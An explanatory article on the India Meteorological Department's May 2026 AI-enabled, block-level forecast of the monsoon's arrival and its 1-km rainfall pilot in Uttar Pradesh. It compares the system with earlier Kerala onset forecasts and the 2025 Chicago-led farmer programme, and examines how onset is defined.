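# India's AI forecast of the monsoon's arrival: the India Meteorological Department's 2026 block-level system and 1-km rainfall pilot

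## How was the monsoon's arrival forecast in India before 2026?

The southwest monsoon is India's main rainy season. From June to September, moist winds from the Indian Ocean bring most parts of the country 70 to 90 percent of their yearly rain. The monsoon reaches Kerala, the state at the southwestern tip of the mainland, around 1 June, and the desert in the northwest about five weeks later. In May 2026 the India Meteorological Department (IMD), the national weather service, began to use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast this advance week by week for more than 3,000 administrative blocks, which are units smaller than a district. Before then, Kerala was the only part of the mainland for which IMD forecast the arrival date weeks ahead.

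The government of the day founded the India Meteorological Department (IMD) in 1875, after a cyclone struck Calcutta in 1864 and the monsoon rains failed in 1866 and 1871, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026) write in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* that forecasting monsoon rain weeks ahead has been an unmet goal for at least 150 years.

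### The advance across the country

In an average year, the first monsoon rains fall over the Andaman and Nicobar Islands around 22 May. After Kerala, the rains move north and west. They normally reach Bengaluru on 3 June, Mbumbai on 11 June, Nagpur on 16 June, Bhopal on 20 June, Delhi on 27 June and Bikaner, in Rajasthan, on 6 July, and cover the whole country by 8 July. Pai, Bandgar and colleagues (2020) calculated these dates from data for 1961 to 2019 in *New Normal Dates of Onset/Progress and Withdrawal of Southwest Monsoon over India*. The new dates replaced an IMD calendar based on data from 149 rainfall stations for 1901 to 1940. That calendar had the monsoon covering the country by 15 July, a date that many texts still give. The revision moved some local dates considerably, such as from 14 to 26 June for Ahmedabad, in Gujarat.

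The onset date varies around these averages from year to year, with a standard deviation of five to eight days over most of the country and nine to ten in parts of the north and northwest. A monsoon that arrives a week early or late is therefore not unusual. The rains advance in surges and can stall for weeks in between. Forecasters draw a line on the map, the Northern Limit of Monsoon, to show how far north the monsoon has advanced on a given day.

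For a farmer without irrigation, the date that matters is the local onset, when lasting rain begins at the farm. Fitzpatrick, Parker and Willetts, in *Assessing the level of spatial homogeneity of the agronomic Indian monsoon onset*, treat it as the best planting date for rain-fed crops. If a farmer sows during a false start, an early wet spell followed by a long dry one, the seedlings die. But waiting leaves less of the season for the crop, and the expected length of the season influences which crop a farmer chooses and how much to spend on it. Misra, Bhardwaj and Mishra (2017) point out in *Local onset and demise of the Indian summer monsoon* that households in rain-fed areas mostly lack formal insurance against a wrong guess. The states of the monsoon core zone, the largely rain-fed belt across central India, had more than 200 million agricultural workers at the most recent census.

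### How IMD declares onset over Kerala

The India Meteorological Department (IMD) officially declares the monsoon's onset over Kerala. It has recorded the onset date for more than a century, according to *Artificial skill in monsoon onset prediction* (2019). Since 2006 it has based the declaration on three tests, set out in its *Monsoon* guidelines.

The rainfall test uses 14 stations, which run along the coast from Thiruvananthapuram to Mangalore, in neighbouring Karnataka, and include the islands of Minicoy and Amini. After 10 May, at least 60 percent of the stations that report must each record 2.5 mm of rain or more on two consecutive days, which means nine stations if all 14 report. If the other two tests are also met, IMD declares onset on the second day.

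The wind test requires westerly winds over the southern Arabian Sea to extend up to the level where air pressure is 600 hectopascals, a little over 4 km above the sea. It also requires the westerly wind near Kerala to blow at about 15 to 20 knots much lower down, at 925 hectopascals.

IMD's last test uses a satellite measurement of outgoing longwave radiation, the heat that the Earth and its clouds send out to space. High cloud tops are cold and radiate little, so a low reading points to deep rain clouds. The reading must be below 200 watts per square metre over a patch of sea off the Kerala coast.

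Rain alone is a poor test of the monsoon's arrival because thunderstorms also bring rain to southern India beforehand. The wind test detects the strong low-level wind that crosses the equator near Somalia and turns towards India before the monsoon's heavy rain begins. IMD relied on rainfall at seven stations until 2005.

No such rule existed for the rest of the mainland. Pai and colleagues, most of them IMD scientists, wrote in 2020 that IMD declared the monsoon's arrival there "in a subjective manner". Its forecasters looked for a sharp rise in rainfall that lasted a few days, together with changes in the winds.

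### The yearly forecast of the Kerala date

The India Meteorological Department (IMD) has forecast the date the monsoon reaches Kerala every year since 2005, with a stated model error of four days either way. In 2020 it issued the forecast on 15 May (IMD, *Forecast of the Onset Date of Southwest Monsoon*, 2020), 17 days before the monsoon arrived.

The method is statistical. It does not simulate the atmosphere; it relies on conditions that in past years tended to come before an early or a late onset. The India Meteorological Department's office in Pune describes a version with six such predictors:

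| Predictor | Period | Correlation with onset date, 1975–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sea surface temperature, southeast Indian Ocean | January | 0.41 |
| Minimum air temperature at six stations, mainly in northwest India | 16 April–15 May | −0.63 |
| West-to-east wind near the surface, equatorial south Indian Ocean | 1–15 May | 0.52 |
| Outgoing longwave radiation, Indo-China | 1–15 May | 0.43 |
| Outgoing longwave radiation, southwest Pacific | 1–15 May | −0.54 |
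| Date of the pre-monsoon rainfall peak, southern India | Pre-monsoon season | 0.65 |

A positive correlation means that a higher value goes with a later onset. The monsoon tends to arrive early after warm nights in the northwest in late April and early May, and late when the pre-monsoon showers peak late. None of the six predictors is strong enough to forecast the onset alone. The strongest, at 0.65, accounts for only about 42 percent (0.65 squared) of the variation in the onset date.

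IMD combines them by principal component regression. The six predictors partly rise and fall together, so IMD first condenses them into components, weighted sums that capture their shared movements. It keeps the first three, which hold about 79 percent of the variability of the whole set. It then fits an equation of the form

D = a + b₁C₁ + b₂C₂ + b₃C₃

where D is the onset date, C₁ to C₃ are the three components, and a and the b's are constants chosen to fit the 26 years from 1975 to 2000 as closely as possible. To make a forecast, IMD puts in the new year's values. The set of predictors has not been constant. The 2016 release, which Punekar News reprinted in *India Meteorological Department forecasts slightly delayed Southwest monsoon* (2016), and the 2020 release both list an upper-level wind over the Indian Ocean and leave out the January sea temperature.

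Twenty-six years is a short record, and a model of this kind usually fits past years better than it predicts new ones, so the forecasts issued since 2005 are a fairer test. The table below covers fifteen of the years from 2005 to 2025. Its dates come from IMD's releases and annual report, The Hindu, a government answer to the Parliament of India, *Monsoon Forecasting* (2012), and The News Minute's *Southwest monsoon likely to hit Kerala by May 27, says IMD* (2025). The last column shows how far off a forecast of 1 June would have been each year.

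| Year | IMD's forecast | Declared onset | Error of forecast (days) | Error of "1 June" (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 10 June | 7 June | 3 | 6 |
| 2006 | 30 May | 26 May | 4 | 6 |
| 2007 | 24 May | 28 May | 4 | 4 |
| 2008 | 29 May | 31 May | 2 | 1 |
| 2009 | 26 May | 23 May | 3 | 9 |
| 2010 | 30 May | 31 May | 1 | 1 |
| 2011 | 31 May | 29 May | 2 | 3 |
| 2012 | 1 June | 5 June | 4 | 4 |
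| 2015 | 30 May | 5 June | 6 | 4 |
| 2016 | 7 June | 8 June | 1 | 7 |
| 2017 | 30 May | 30 May | 0 | 2 |
| 2018 | 29 May | 29 May | 0 | 3 |
| 2019 | 6 June | 8 June | 2 | 7 |
| 2020 | 5 June | 1 June | 4 | 0 |
| 2025 | 27 May | 24 May | 3 | 8 |

IMD counts a forecast as correct when onset falls within four days of the predicted date. By that standard, it was right in fourteen of these fifteen years and wrong in 2015 (it missed again in 2026). This standard is lenient. Four of the fourteen correct forecasts were off by exactly four days, and forecasting 1 June every year would have been correct in nine of the fifteen years.

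A forecast based only on the historical record, like that fixed date, is called climatology. It is the usual baseline, and a forecast has skill if it is more accurate than the baseline. Over these fifteen years, IMD's average error was 2.6 days, about 40 percent less than the fixed date's 4.3. The gain came mostly in unusual years. In 2009, 2016, 2019 and 2025, the monsoon arrived seven to nine days before or after 1 June, and IMD's forecast was never off by more than three days. Fifteen years is a small sample, but it suggests that the forecast had skill for the one event it covered.

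### Ranges, models and probabilities

Meteorologists sort forecasts by lead time, the time between issuing a forecast and the event it predicts. IMD's short-range forecasts cover up to three days, its medium-range forecasts four to ten days, and its extended-range forecasts up to four weeks. Forecasts beyond that are long range and cover a month or a season. Masiwal and colleagues, however, count the first 15 days as medium range.

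Most weather forecasts of recent decades have come from physics-based models, which use physical equations to compute the future state of the atmosphere from its observed state. This requires very large computers. The Indian Institute of Tropical Meteorology, a government research institute, also tried this approach to forecast when the monsoon would reach Kerala. In 2011 its extended range system gave 3 June, five days after the monsoon actually arrived, according to the institute's *Real Time Forecast* page. The date from IMD's statistical model was two days late that year, but one season is not enough to show which method is better.

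An AI weather model learns how the atmosphere changes from decades of past weather data. Some models also use physical equations for part of the calculation. Once trained, an AI model needs a small fraction of the time and computing power that a physics-based model does, and AI models are now often more accurate on common measures.

Small errors in a forecast's starting conditions grow over time. Forecasters therefore run a model many times, from slightly different starting conditions or with random variations built into the model, and call the set of runs an ensemble. If 12 of 40 runs predict that the monsoon will reach a place in the second week, the raw probability for that week is 30 percent. Raw probabilities are often poorly calibrated, meaning that they don't match how often the event happens. If they were well calibrated, the monsoon would arrive in the forecast week in about three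 of every ten cases given a 30 percent probability.

Researchers test a model with hindcasts, which are forecasts for past dates whose weather is already known. Monsoon onset provides few test cases because each place has only one a year. Many AI models were trained on data from 1979 to about 2018, with later fine-tuning, which leaves about six onsets for testing on years outside the training data. To get more test years, Masiwal and colleagues also ran models for 1965 to 1978, before the training data begin. The starting conditions for those years may be less accurate because they predate weather satellites.

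### What the Kerala date could not tell

The 2025 season showed that an early start in Kerala can mean little further north. IMD declared onset there on 24 May, eight days ahead of normal and the earliest date since 2009. The monsoon reached Mumbai two days later, a record 16 days early. It then stalled, and the Northern Limit of Monsoon stayed on a line from Mumbai to Puri, on the east coast, from the end of May until 16 June. Nagpur lies north of that line and normally gets the monsoon on 16 June, so the rains could not reach it early. A farmer near Nagpur who took the news from Kerala as a signal to sow early would have waited more than two weeks for the monsoon. The advance then sped up again, and the monsoon covered the country by 29 June, nine days ahead of normal.

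Fitzpatrick and colleagues looked for regional patterns in monsoon onset using satellite rainfall data from 1998 to 2014. Around each point, they drew the largest rectangle in which at least 80 percent of the grid cells had onset dates that moved earlier or later together from year to year. These rectangles clustered in three areas: the Arabian Sea with the Western Ghats (the mountains along India's west coast), the Bay of Bengal, and north-central India. Kerala was at best on the edge of one, and onset there did not vary in step even with onset in immediately neighbouring areas. Most of the southeast, the east coast and the northwest fell outside every rectangle, which suggests that local storms strongly influence the timing there.

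These results concern onset as measured by rainfall, which can come weeks before the date on IMD's maps, so they bear only indirectly on the official Kerala date. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the official forecast as skilful for Kerala but finds little correlation between onset there and onset in the rest of the country. An IMD official likewise told reporters in May 2025 that an early or late onset over Kerala need not mean the same elsewhere. IMD also found no association between the date the monsoon first appears over the Andaman Sea and the date of its onset over Kerala.

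For the rest of the country, IMD published maps of the monsoon's current extent and short forecasts of its next advance. Aitken and colleagues say those forecasts looked one to three days ahead. Some looked a little further. In a release of 17 June 2026, listed by the India Meteorological Department (2026), IMD forecast that the monsoon would enter more of Telangana, Odisha, Jharkhand and Bihar around 23 June, six days later. IMD's extended range forecasts covered the following weeks, but their maps show rainfall, temperature and wind, so a farmer would have had to work out an onset date from them. Many planting and purchasing decisions require more than a week's notice, and for those a farmer outside Kerala had little information beyond the normal onset date and the weather so far that year.

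## What did the India Meteorological Department launch in May 2026, and was it the first of its kind?

On 12 May 2026, Jitendra Singh, India's minister of state for earth sciences, launched two IMD forecast services in New Delhi. One, issued every Wednesday, gives probabilities of the monsoon's arrival over the following four weeks for 3,196 blocks. The other forecasts rainfall in the northern state of Uttar Pradesh on a 1-km grid, up to ten days ahead.

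IMD had not used AI to forecast the monsoon's advance before, but others in India had. In 2025 the agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of local onset to about 38 million farmers, using a system built by a team led by the University of Chicago. No source shows that this team had any part in IMD's system.

### The two forecasts

IMD's monsoon forecast gives probabilities for when the monsoon will arrive, rather than naming a date for each block. M. Ravichandran, the senior civil servant at the Ministry of Earth Sciences, said at the launch that IMD had "never said quantitatively" when the monsoon would reach a particular district or block, according to Informist's *IMD to issue granular forecast of southwest monsoon advancement in 15 states* (2026).

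Mrutyunjay Mohapatra, the head of IMD, went further and promised that on the day IMD declares onset over Kerala, people would also learn when the monsoon would arrive in Uttar Pradesh, Madhya Pradesh, Punjab, Haryana or Delhi. The forecast's four-week range is barely long enough for that. Delhi's normal onset date is 26 days after Kerala's, just inside the range, but Bikaner's is five weeks after. Farmers that far along the monsoon's path would have to wait for a forecast issued on a later Wednesday.

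The Uttar Pradesh forecast predicts how much rain will fall each hour, and it stays useful after the monsoon has arrived. A farmer there could use the monsoon-arrival forecast in early June to plan sowing, then the rainfall forecast in July to decide whether to irrigate. IMD chose the state because it has a dense network of rain gauges and weather stations, Informist reported. Officials expect to extend the 1-km forecasts to other states if those states install more instruments. IMD's current national systems have resolutions of 4 to 12.5 km, according to the news site Goemkarponn.

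Some reports treated the two products as one. The summary at the top of *Now, get AI-enabled weather forecast from IMD* (Sharma, 2026) describes a single platform for 16 states "with 1 km resolution". Only the Uttar Pradesh forecast has that resolution, and the monsoon forecast is no finer than block level.

Neither product forecasts how wet the whole season will be. At the launch, IMD expected below-normal rain across most of the country, and it said the new models had no connection with that outlook, according to Rediff's *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (2026).

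Reports differ on whether the monsoon forecast began as a trial or as a regular service. The Week's *Union minister Jitendra Singh launches AI-enabled systems for hyper-local weather forecasts* (2026), a news agency story, calls both products pilots. Informist and Rediff use the word only for the Uttar Pradesh forecast. Goemkarponn reported that the monsoon system had completed two successful trial runs and would be in operational use throughout the season, but did not say when the trials took place or what counted as success. The confusion may come from the wording of the announcement. The Tribune's *AI-enabled weather systems to deliver hyper-local forecasts, monsoon updates* names both products in one sentence that ends "as a pilot service", which could describe both or only the Uttar Pradesh forecast.

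### Who built them

According to Sharma, IMD developed the systems jointly with the Indian Institute of Tropical Meteorology in Pune and the National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting, which develops and runs physics-based models. All three belong to the Ministry of Earth Sciences.

They appear to have divided the work. Rediff credits the National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting with the Uttar Pradesh pilot. For the monsoon forecast, the Indian Institute of Tropical Meteorology developed the method of blending different models into one set of probabilities. This detail is second-hand, from *What has the IMD announced ahead of this year's monsoon?*, exam-preparation company SuperKalam's digest of an article in The Hindu. Singh described the components only in general terms, as AI-based models, extended range forecasts and statistical techniques.

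The agriculture ministry seems to have started the project. *IMD unveils 'block-level' monsoon forecast model* (2026), SuperKalam's summary of another report in The Hindu, says the ministry asked for the system so that farmers could time their sowing better. Rediff says only that the developers consulted the ministry. Both accounts fit the forecast's design. Ravichandran said it looks for five days of continuous rain with no prolonged dry spell in the following 30 days, and such a dry spell matters far more to a farmer who has already sown than to someone mapping the monsoon's progress.

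### Where the monsoon forecast applies

The 3,196 blocks make up about 44 percent of India's roughly 7,200. Informist lists the states:

| Extent of coverage | States |
|---|---|
| Whole state | Punjab, Haryana, Uttarakhand, Madhya Pradesh, Chhattisgarh |
| Most of the state | Himachal Pradesh, Gujarat, Rajasthan, Uttar Pradesh, Jharkhand, West Bengal, Odisha |
| Part of the state | Bihar, Maharashtra, Telangana |

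Kerala is not on the list, so the new system does not replace the yearly forecast of when the monsoon will reach Kerala. The rest of the far south and the northeastern states are also left out.

Officials explained the choice of states by pointing to the monsoon core zone. Goemkarponn places all the covered states in this zone and says IMD had obtained encouraging results there. The explanation fits Madhya Pradesh and Chhattisgarh well, but it fits Punjab, Haryana, Himachal Pradesh and Uttarakhand less well. These northern states lie outside the central belt, and farmers in Punjab irrigate nearly all their cropland. Rediff's description of the blocks as "largely concentrated in rainfed regions" fits the full list better.

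IMD plans to extend coverage gradually. According to SuperKalam, a forecast for every block in India would need more weather observations than many states now collect.

The accounts differ on several details of the launch, though none of the differences changes the picture much:

- **The date.** Rediff puts the launch on Monday, 11 May. Outlook Business also gives 11 May, but further down the same article it cites the earth sciences ministry's release for 12 May. Informist published its story from the press conference on the afternoon of Tuesday, 12 May, and the news agencies agree with it. The launch took place on 12 May.
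- **The number of states.** Sharma gives 16 states, where Informist and Rediff give 15 states and one union territory, a unit that the central government administers more directly. The larger figure evidently counts the territory as a state. Informist does not name it, but it is probably Delhi, which Mohapatra mentioned in his list of places.
- **The number of blocks.** Informist, Rediff and SuperKalam all have 3,196 blocks. Goemkarponn has "nearly 3,067 sub-districts", and Sharma more than 3,000. In India "sub-district" often means a tehsil, a unit of land administration whose boundaries need not match those of a block, so the two exact figures may count different things. One may also simply be older. The figure of 3,196 has the better support.

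### How the forecast is supposed to reach farmers

IMD produces the probabilities and relies on the agriculture ministry to get them to farmers. The ministry has built application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one computer system draw data from another, so state governments or farming app developers could collect each week's forecast automatically. Goemkarponn reported that IMD would also put the forecasts online.

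The ministry's other route is Agri Stack, the government's set of linked digital records about farmers, their land and their crops. By early 2026 the government had issued more than 76 million farmer IDs and surveyed 235 million crop plots, according to the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office. These records could show who should receive each local forecast, since a message about one block is useful only to the people who farm there, and a list of telephone numbers alone does not identify them.

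Singh said the forecast would reach farmers through channels including mobile phones, radio, television and print, and that district officials and village council members would pass it on to people without phones. Mohapatra also mentioned display boards at vegetable markets. He named the Krishi Sakhi and Pashu Sakhi too, rural self-help groups whose members would spread the forecast in their blocks and villages.

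IMD already sends forecasts and farming advice itself through two mobile apps, Meghdoot and Mausam, and through social media. In March, the Ministry of Earth Sciences (2026) told parliament that IMD had also connected its services to the digital platforms of 21 state governments, which about 15.6 million farmers use. That is well under half the number who received the agriculture ministry's text messages in 2025. The reports of the launch give no target for the number of farmers to reach in 2026, so the size of the audience depended on how the agriculture ministry would use IMD's forecasts.

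### What was new

The monsoon forecast is IMD's first AI-enabled forecast of the monsoon's advance, as The Tribune reports. Sharma calls it the "first ever" of its kind for the country, and Rediff calls it "the country's first", but both claims are too broad.

Forecasts for individual blocks were not new. *Block level weather forecast using direct model output from NWP models*, by Kumar, Chattopadhayay and colleagues, records that IMD introduced weather forecasts for 655 districts and 6,500 blocks on 1 June 2014. The 2026 system covers about half as many blocks. The 2014 forecasts came directly from two physics-based models, one with a grid spacing of 9 km. In June 2018 IMD added two more models to forecast severe weather at block level six or seven days ahead. Mukherjee reported at the time that they reduced the area of a grid cell from 530 to 144 square kilometres.

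IMD had been running physics-based models, and issuing local forecasts from them, for more than a decade. This contradicts Marcou (2026), who writes in *The rains are coming*, a magazine article about the Chicago-led programme, that IMD cannot afford to run such models and has had to rely on historical averages.

IMD had already tried to get finer rainfall information from AI before the Uttar Pradesh pilot. In March 2026 the Ministry of Earth Sciences told parliament that IMD had developed meteoGAN, a tool that gives rainfall information at a resolution of 300 metres. The ministry did not say whether the tool makes forecasts or, if it does, how far ahead, so the 1-km product may still be IMD's first AI-based rainfall forecast at such a fine scale for a whole state.

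In 2025, farmers in 13 states received an AI forecast of the monsoon's arrival, so the India Meteorological Department's 2026 system was not India's first.

### The 2025 programme

The programme grew out of the 2023 United Nations climate conference in Dubai, where the United Arab Emirates and the Gates Foundation offered funding for better weather forecasts for farmers. Climate scientists and economists at the University of Chicago then set up the Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative. Its directors include Pedram Hassanzadeh, who helped create one of the early AI weather models, and the economists Amir Jina and Michael Kremer, a Nobel laureate. Part of the money came through AIM for Scale, an organisation that the same two funders support.

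Marcou writes that by early 2025 the initiative had made its case to the Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers' Welfare, and the two drew up a plan for that summer. According to the Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative, the ministry led the programme. It decided whether to send out the forecasts, and sent them through m-Kisan, a government text-message service for farmers that has run since 2013.

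The Chicago group supplied the forecast. It recruited researchers from the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore and the University of California, Berkeley, and they tested seven models on monsoon seasons going back to 1965. They chose Google's NeuralGCM and the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The team blended both with more than a century of IMD's rainfall records to obtain probabilities for about a month ahead.

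Precision Development, a nonprofit that advises small farmers by phone, turned these probabilities into text messages and tested the messages with farmers (Precision Development, 2025). Marcou reports that the organisation worked in 13 local languages. The economists had asked farmers in earlier trials what kind of forecast they wanted, and William Boos, the Berkeley climate scientist on the team, called the economists' contribution the "secret sauce".

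The team produced forecasts for several weeks between May and July 2025. The ministry announced the results in September. Free Press Journal's *Ministry of Agriculture & Farmer Welfare Send AI-Based Monsoon Forecasts Via SMS* (2025) reported nearly 38 million recipients that month, and the Press Information Bureau later gave a figure of 38.8 million. In Odisha, the state government reached almost a million more with voice messages, according to the University of Chicago.

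Precision Development calls this the largest targeted delivery of AI weather forecasts to farmers anywhere. But the figure counts people the ministry messaged, and some of them will not have read the message. The University of Chicago said in 2025 that it would use surveys to find out how many people had read the messages.

The two efforts look much alike from outside:

| | 2025 programme | 2026 monsoon forecast |
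|---|---|---|
| Who produced the forecast | Team led by the University of Chicago | IMD, with two other government institutes |
| Who sent or shares it | Agriculture ministry, by text message | IMD, and the agriculture ministry through its interfaces and Agri Stack |
| Coverage | 13 states | 3,196 blocks in 15 states and one union territory |
| Range | About four weeks | Four weeks |
| Form | Probabilities of local onset | Probabilities of the monsoon's advance |
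| Recipients | About 38 million by text message | No figure at launch |

The 2025 programme was the first to use AI to forecast the monsoon's local onset and to send the results to farmers on a large scale. IMD's forecast was the first of this kind from the national weather service, which had the authority and staff to issue one every year. According to SuperKalam, it was also the first to forecast the monsoon's arrival block by block.

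### Whether the 2025 team worked on IMD's system

There is little evidence of a direct link between the two systems, though their resemblance raises the possibility that IMD took over the Chicago team's system or built its own with the team's help. Sharma and Goemkarponn name only the three government institutes as developers. The Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative's *Forecasting the Onset of the Indian Monsoon* lists six team members from the University of Chicago, its Indian trust and Berkeley, but none from IMD or the other two institutes.

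IMD did have contact with the Chicago team, however. The 2025 forecast depended on IMD's rainfall records. Sivananda Pai, who headed IMD's division for advice to farmers, publicly praised the method and said that correcting the AI models with those records was "key to generate accurate predictions". People at IMD therefore knew the Chicago team's method. Marcou also writes that the initiative was training Indian scientists to run and evaluate the models, but does not say where those scientists worked.

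Marcou's article, published on 31 May 2026, almost three weeks after IMD's launch, does not mention IMD's new system. It describes the Chicago team's next step as extending its own forecast to all Indian farmers. The omission may mean little, because the article could have been finished before the launch. But a team that had just helped the national weather service launch a forecast would have had good reason to mention it. IMD may have borrowed the general approach or reached it independently, since forecasters were blending models with historical records long before either project began.

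## What counts as the monsoon having arrived in one place?

A 40 percent chance that the monsoon will arrive next week is hard to interpret without a definition of arrival. Ravichandran told Rediff and other outlets that, for its 2026 system, IMD defines arrival as five days of continuous rain with no prolonged dry spell in the next 30 days, which excludes false starts.

Officials did not say at the launch how much rain the five days must bring or how long a dry spell must last to count as prolonged, and both figures are needed to apply this definition to a rainfall record. The India Meteorological Department (IMD) does give such figures in *Consecutive Dry Days Insights*, a set of block-level graphs from its farm advisory division. There, a wet spell is at least five days in a row with 2.5 mm of rain or more each, and dry spells are counted at 7, 14 and 21 days in a row with less than 2.5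 mm each. IMD has not said that the monsoon forecast uses any of these figures. Week-long dry spells are much more common than three-week ones, so defining "prolonged" as seven days would reject more early wet spells and give later onset dates than defining it as 21.

### The Moron–Robertson definition

IMD's wording closely resembles a definition that the climate scientists Vincent Moron and Andrew Robertson published in 2014 for use in farming. The Chicago-led team adapted it for the 2025 forecasts, and its figures are public:

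| | IMD's 2026 definition, as officials described it | Moron–Robertson definition |
|---|---|---|
| Start of search | Not given | 1 April |
| Wet spell | Five days of continuous rain | First five-day wet spell whose total reaches the local threshold |
| Date of onset | Not given | First day of that spell with at least 1 mm of rain |
| Dry spell that rules out onset | "Prolonged" | Any ten days with less than 5 mm in total |
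| Period checked for dry spells | 30 days | 30 days |

The local threshold is the rain that a typical five-day wet spell brings to that place, and is meant to be enough for seeds to germinate. Masiwal and colleagues prefer this to a single national figure because farmers have adapted their practices to the local climate. A spell of 30 mm might therefore count as the start of the monsoon in a dry part of Rajasthan but not in Odisha.

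Suppose that the threshold at some place is 40 mm, and that one year's rain falls like this:

| Dates | Total rain |
|---|---|
| 1–9 June | 0 mm |
| 10–14 June | 48 mm |
| 15–24 June | 3 mm |
| 25–28 June | 0 mm |
| 29 June–3 July | 55 mm |
| 4–29 July | Regular rain, with no dry spell |

The spell that begins on 10 June passes the 40 mm threshold, but only 3 mm of rain falls in the ten days after it. That is less than 5 mm, so the spell is a false start. The spell that begins on 29 June also passes the threshold, and no ten-day dry spell follows within 30 days, so the local onset is 29 June.

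Nobody could have known this on 14 June, because a farmer who had just measured 48 mm in five days had the same evidence as a farmer in a year when the rain continued. The dry spell met the definition only around 24 June, too late for anyone who had already sown. Farmers who waited for certainty would have lost a month of the growing season, because the 30 days after 29 June end on 29 July.

The date can also depend on very little rain. If another 6 mm had fallen on 20 June, no ten-day period would have been dry enough to rule out the first spell, and the onset date would have been 10 June, 19 days earlier. A small error in the rainfall record can shift the date by just as much.

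### The 30-day problem

To forecast onset under this definition, a model must predict the wet spell and the next 30 days. A forecast of onset five days ahead needs about 35 days of predicted rainfall, and one 15 days ahead needs about 45. A forecast four weeks ahead, the limit of IMD's range, needs about 58.

Current AI weather models cannot predict rainfall that far ahead with any skill, as Aitken and colleagues acknowledge, and IMD's physics-based models also lose skill well before then. IMD's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) on Monsoon* says its extended range rainfall forecasts have significant skill up to two to three weeks ahead over central India and about two weeks ahead over the smaller meteorological subdivisions.

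No weather model can therefore directly forecast the monsoon's arrival under the definition that best suits farmers. The Chicago-led team compensated by using past rainfall records to give a predicted wet spell less weight on dates when such spells have often been false starts. IMD's system also includes statistical techniques, which may serve the same purpose, but IMD has not explained how the system handles the dry-spell condition.

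### Counting only from onset over Kerala

The Chicago-led team removed many false starts more simply, by ignoring any rain that fell before the monsoon reached Kerala. Most false starts occur in the semi-arid northwest, often in early May, when the monsoon is normally still two months away. The team applied this rule differently in the benchmark tests it used to choose AI models than in the live forecasts that went to farmers.

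For the benchmark, Masiwal and colleagues used a fixed cut-off of 2 June, the median onset date over Kerala from 1901 to 2024. They chose a fixed date because a forecaster working in May does not yet know when the monsoon will reach Kerala. They also dropped the dry-spell condition, so the first sufficiently wet spell after 2 June counted as onset even if a dry spell followed.

This removed about 74 percent of false onsets and made the models much easier to test. The researchers needed only 19 days of predicted rainfall to check for onset in the next 15 days, because a five-day spell that starts on day 15 ends on day 19.

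The live system kept the dry-spell condition but replaced the fixed cut-off with the date IMD declared onset over Kerala that year. Aitken and colleagues explain that this choice came partly from focus groups, in which farmers generally did not regard rain in April or May as monsoon rain, even when no long dry spell followed. A forecast of such an early onset might have been correct by the Moron–Robertson definition, but farmers probably would not have acted on it.

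In the example above, the benchmark would give 10 June as the onset date and the live system would give 29 June. The two also differ in years when the monsoon reaches Kerala unusually early or late. In 2025 it arrived nine days before the cut-off, but the benchmark's rule excludes any onset before June. In 2026 IMD declared onset over Kerala on 4 June, two days after the cut-off (India Meteorological Department, *Southwest Monsoon has set in over Kerala, today the 4th June, 2026*, 2026).

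The accuracy figures for the benchmark and the live system measure different things because their onset rules differ. The benchmark measures how well models predict the first substantial rain after 2 June. About a quarter of the false onsets remained in it, so a model could score well by correctly predicting a wet spell that would have ruined a farmer's crop. The live system's scores are for predicting rain that lasts, which is closer to what a farmer wants to know.

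The team also avoided sending forecasts to areas where dry spells had often followed onset in the past. This made the forecasts safer to use but left out farmers who are especially exposed to false starts. IMD's 2026 forecast covers most of Rajasthan, in the northwest, so IMD has to deal with false starts where they are most common.

Informist reported that Mohapatra promised to link the other states' dates to the Kerala declaration, which suggests that IMD also treats Kerala as the starting point. But IMD has not said whether its system ignores rain that falls before onset there, such as a wet spell in late May.

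### Dating the monsoon by wind

Researchers who study the monsoon as a whole can date it by the winds instead. Masiwal and colleagues tested the models on one such measure, the Webster–Yang index, as well as on local rainfall:

WYI = U₂₀₀ − U₈₅₀

Here U₂₀₀ is the average west-to-east wind at a pressure of 200 hectopascals, about 12 km above the sea, and U₈₅₀ is the same at 850 hectopascals, about 1.5 km up. The averages cover a region from East Africa to Vietnam and from the equator to 20°N. As the monsoon sets in, westerly winds strengthen at the lower level and easterly winds at the upper one, so the index falls. Onset is the day when the index's seven-day average passes the normal value for 2 June.

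The index gives a single date each year for the entire region, so a farmer near Nagpur gets the same date as a farmer near Delhi. This date is easier to forecast than local rain because wind patterns on this scale are more predictable and the timing of their yearly change varies only modestly. A model can therefore predict the date well but be much worse at predicting when rain will reach a particular farm.

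Winds still played a small part in the 2025 live forecasts, through the wind test that IMD applies before it declares onset over Kerala.

### IMD's declared advance

Once the monsoon reaches Kerala, IMD follows different guidelines to declare its advance over the rest of the country. Forecasters move the Northern Limit of Monsoon forward when rain falls over parts of a subdivision, as long as the line remains continuous. They may also look at the band of heaviest cloud along the west coast and satellite images of moisture in the air.

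These guidelines set no minimum rainfall for a place and do not require forecasters to wait to see whether a dry spell follows. They suit a national map that IMD must update every day, but the resulting dates can be earlier or later than the local onset. A district can get enough lasting rain to sow before the line reaches it, because forecasters do not extend the line to isolated areas of rain. The line can also pass over a farm that has had hardly any rain.

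The second case caused confusion in June 2026. In Business Today's *Monsoon is here, so where's the rain?* (2026), meteorologists explained that the monsoon's advance and its activity are not always the same. IMD has separate terms for the two, so it can still call the monsoon "weak" in a subdivision after it has arrived there, if rainfall is less than half the normal amount. A farmer can therefore be right not to sow even after a forecaster has correctly said that the monsoon has arrived in the district.

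A study by the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and Gauhati University, published in November 2026, shows how much the answer can depend on the definition. The researchers looked for places where rainfall onsets link up into clusters, and defined large-scale onset as the point when local rainfall joins the largest cluster, according to Deccan Chronicle's *IIT-M study Offers New Way To Identify When Monsoon Actually Arrives* (2026).

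*Monsoon's first large-scale onset occurs over Northeast India* (Palicha, 2026) reports, from 84 years of rainfall data, that the monsoon first takes shape over northeastern India around 15 May, nearly three weeks before it is established over the peninsula. A rule that ignores all rain before onset over Kerala would discard this early phase. That has little effect on IMD's new forecast, which does not cover the northeastern states, but it would become a problem if IMD extended the forecast there with such a rule.

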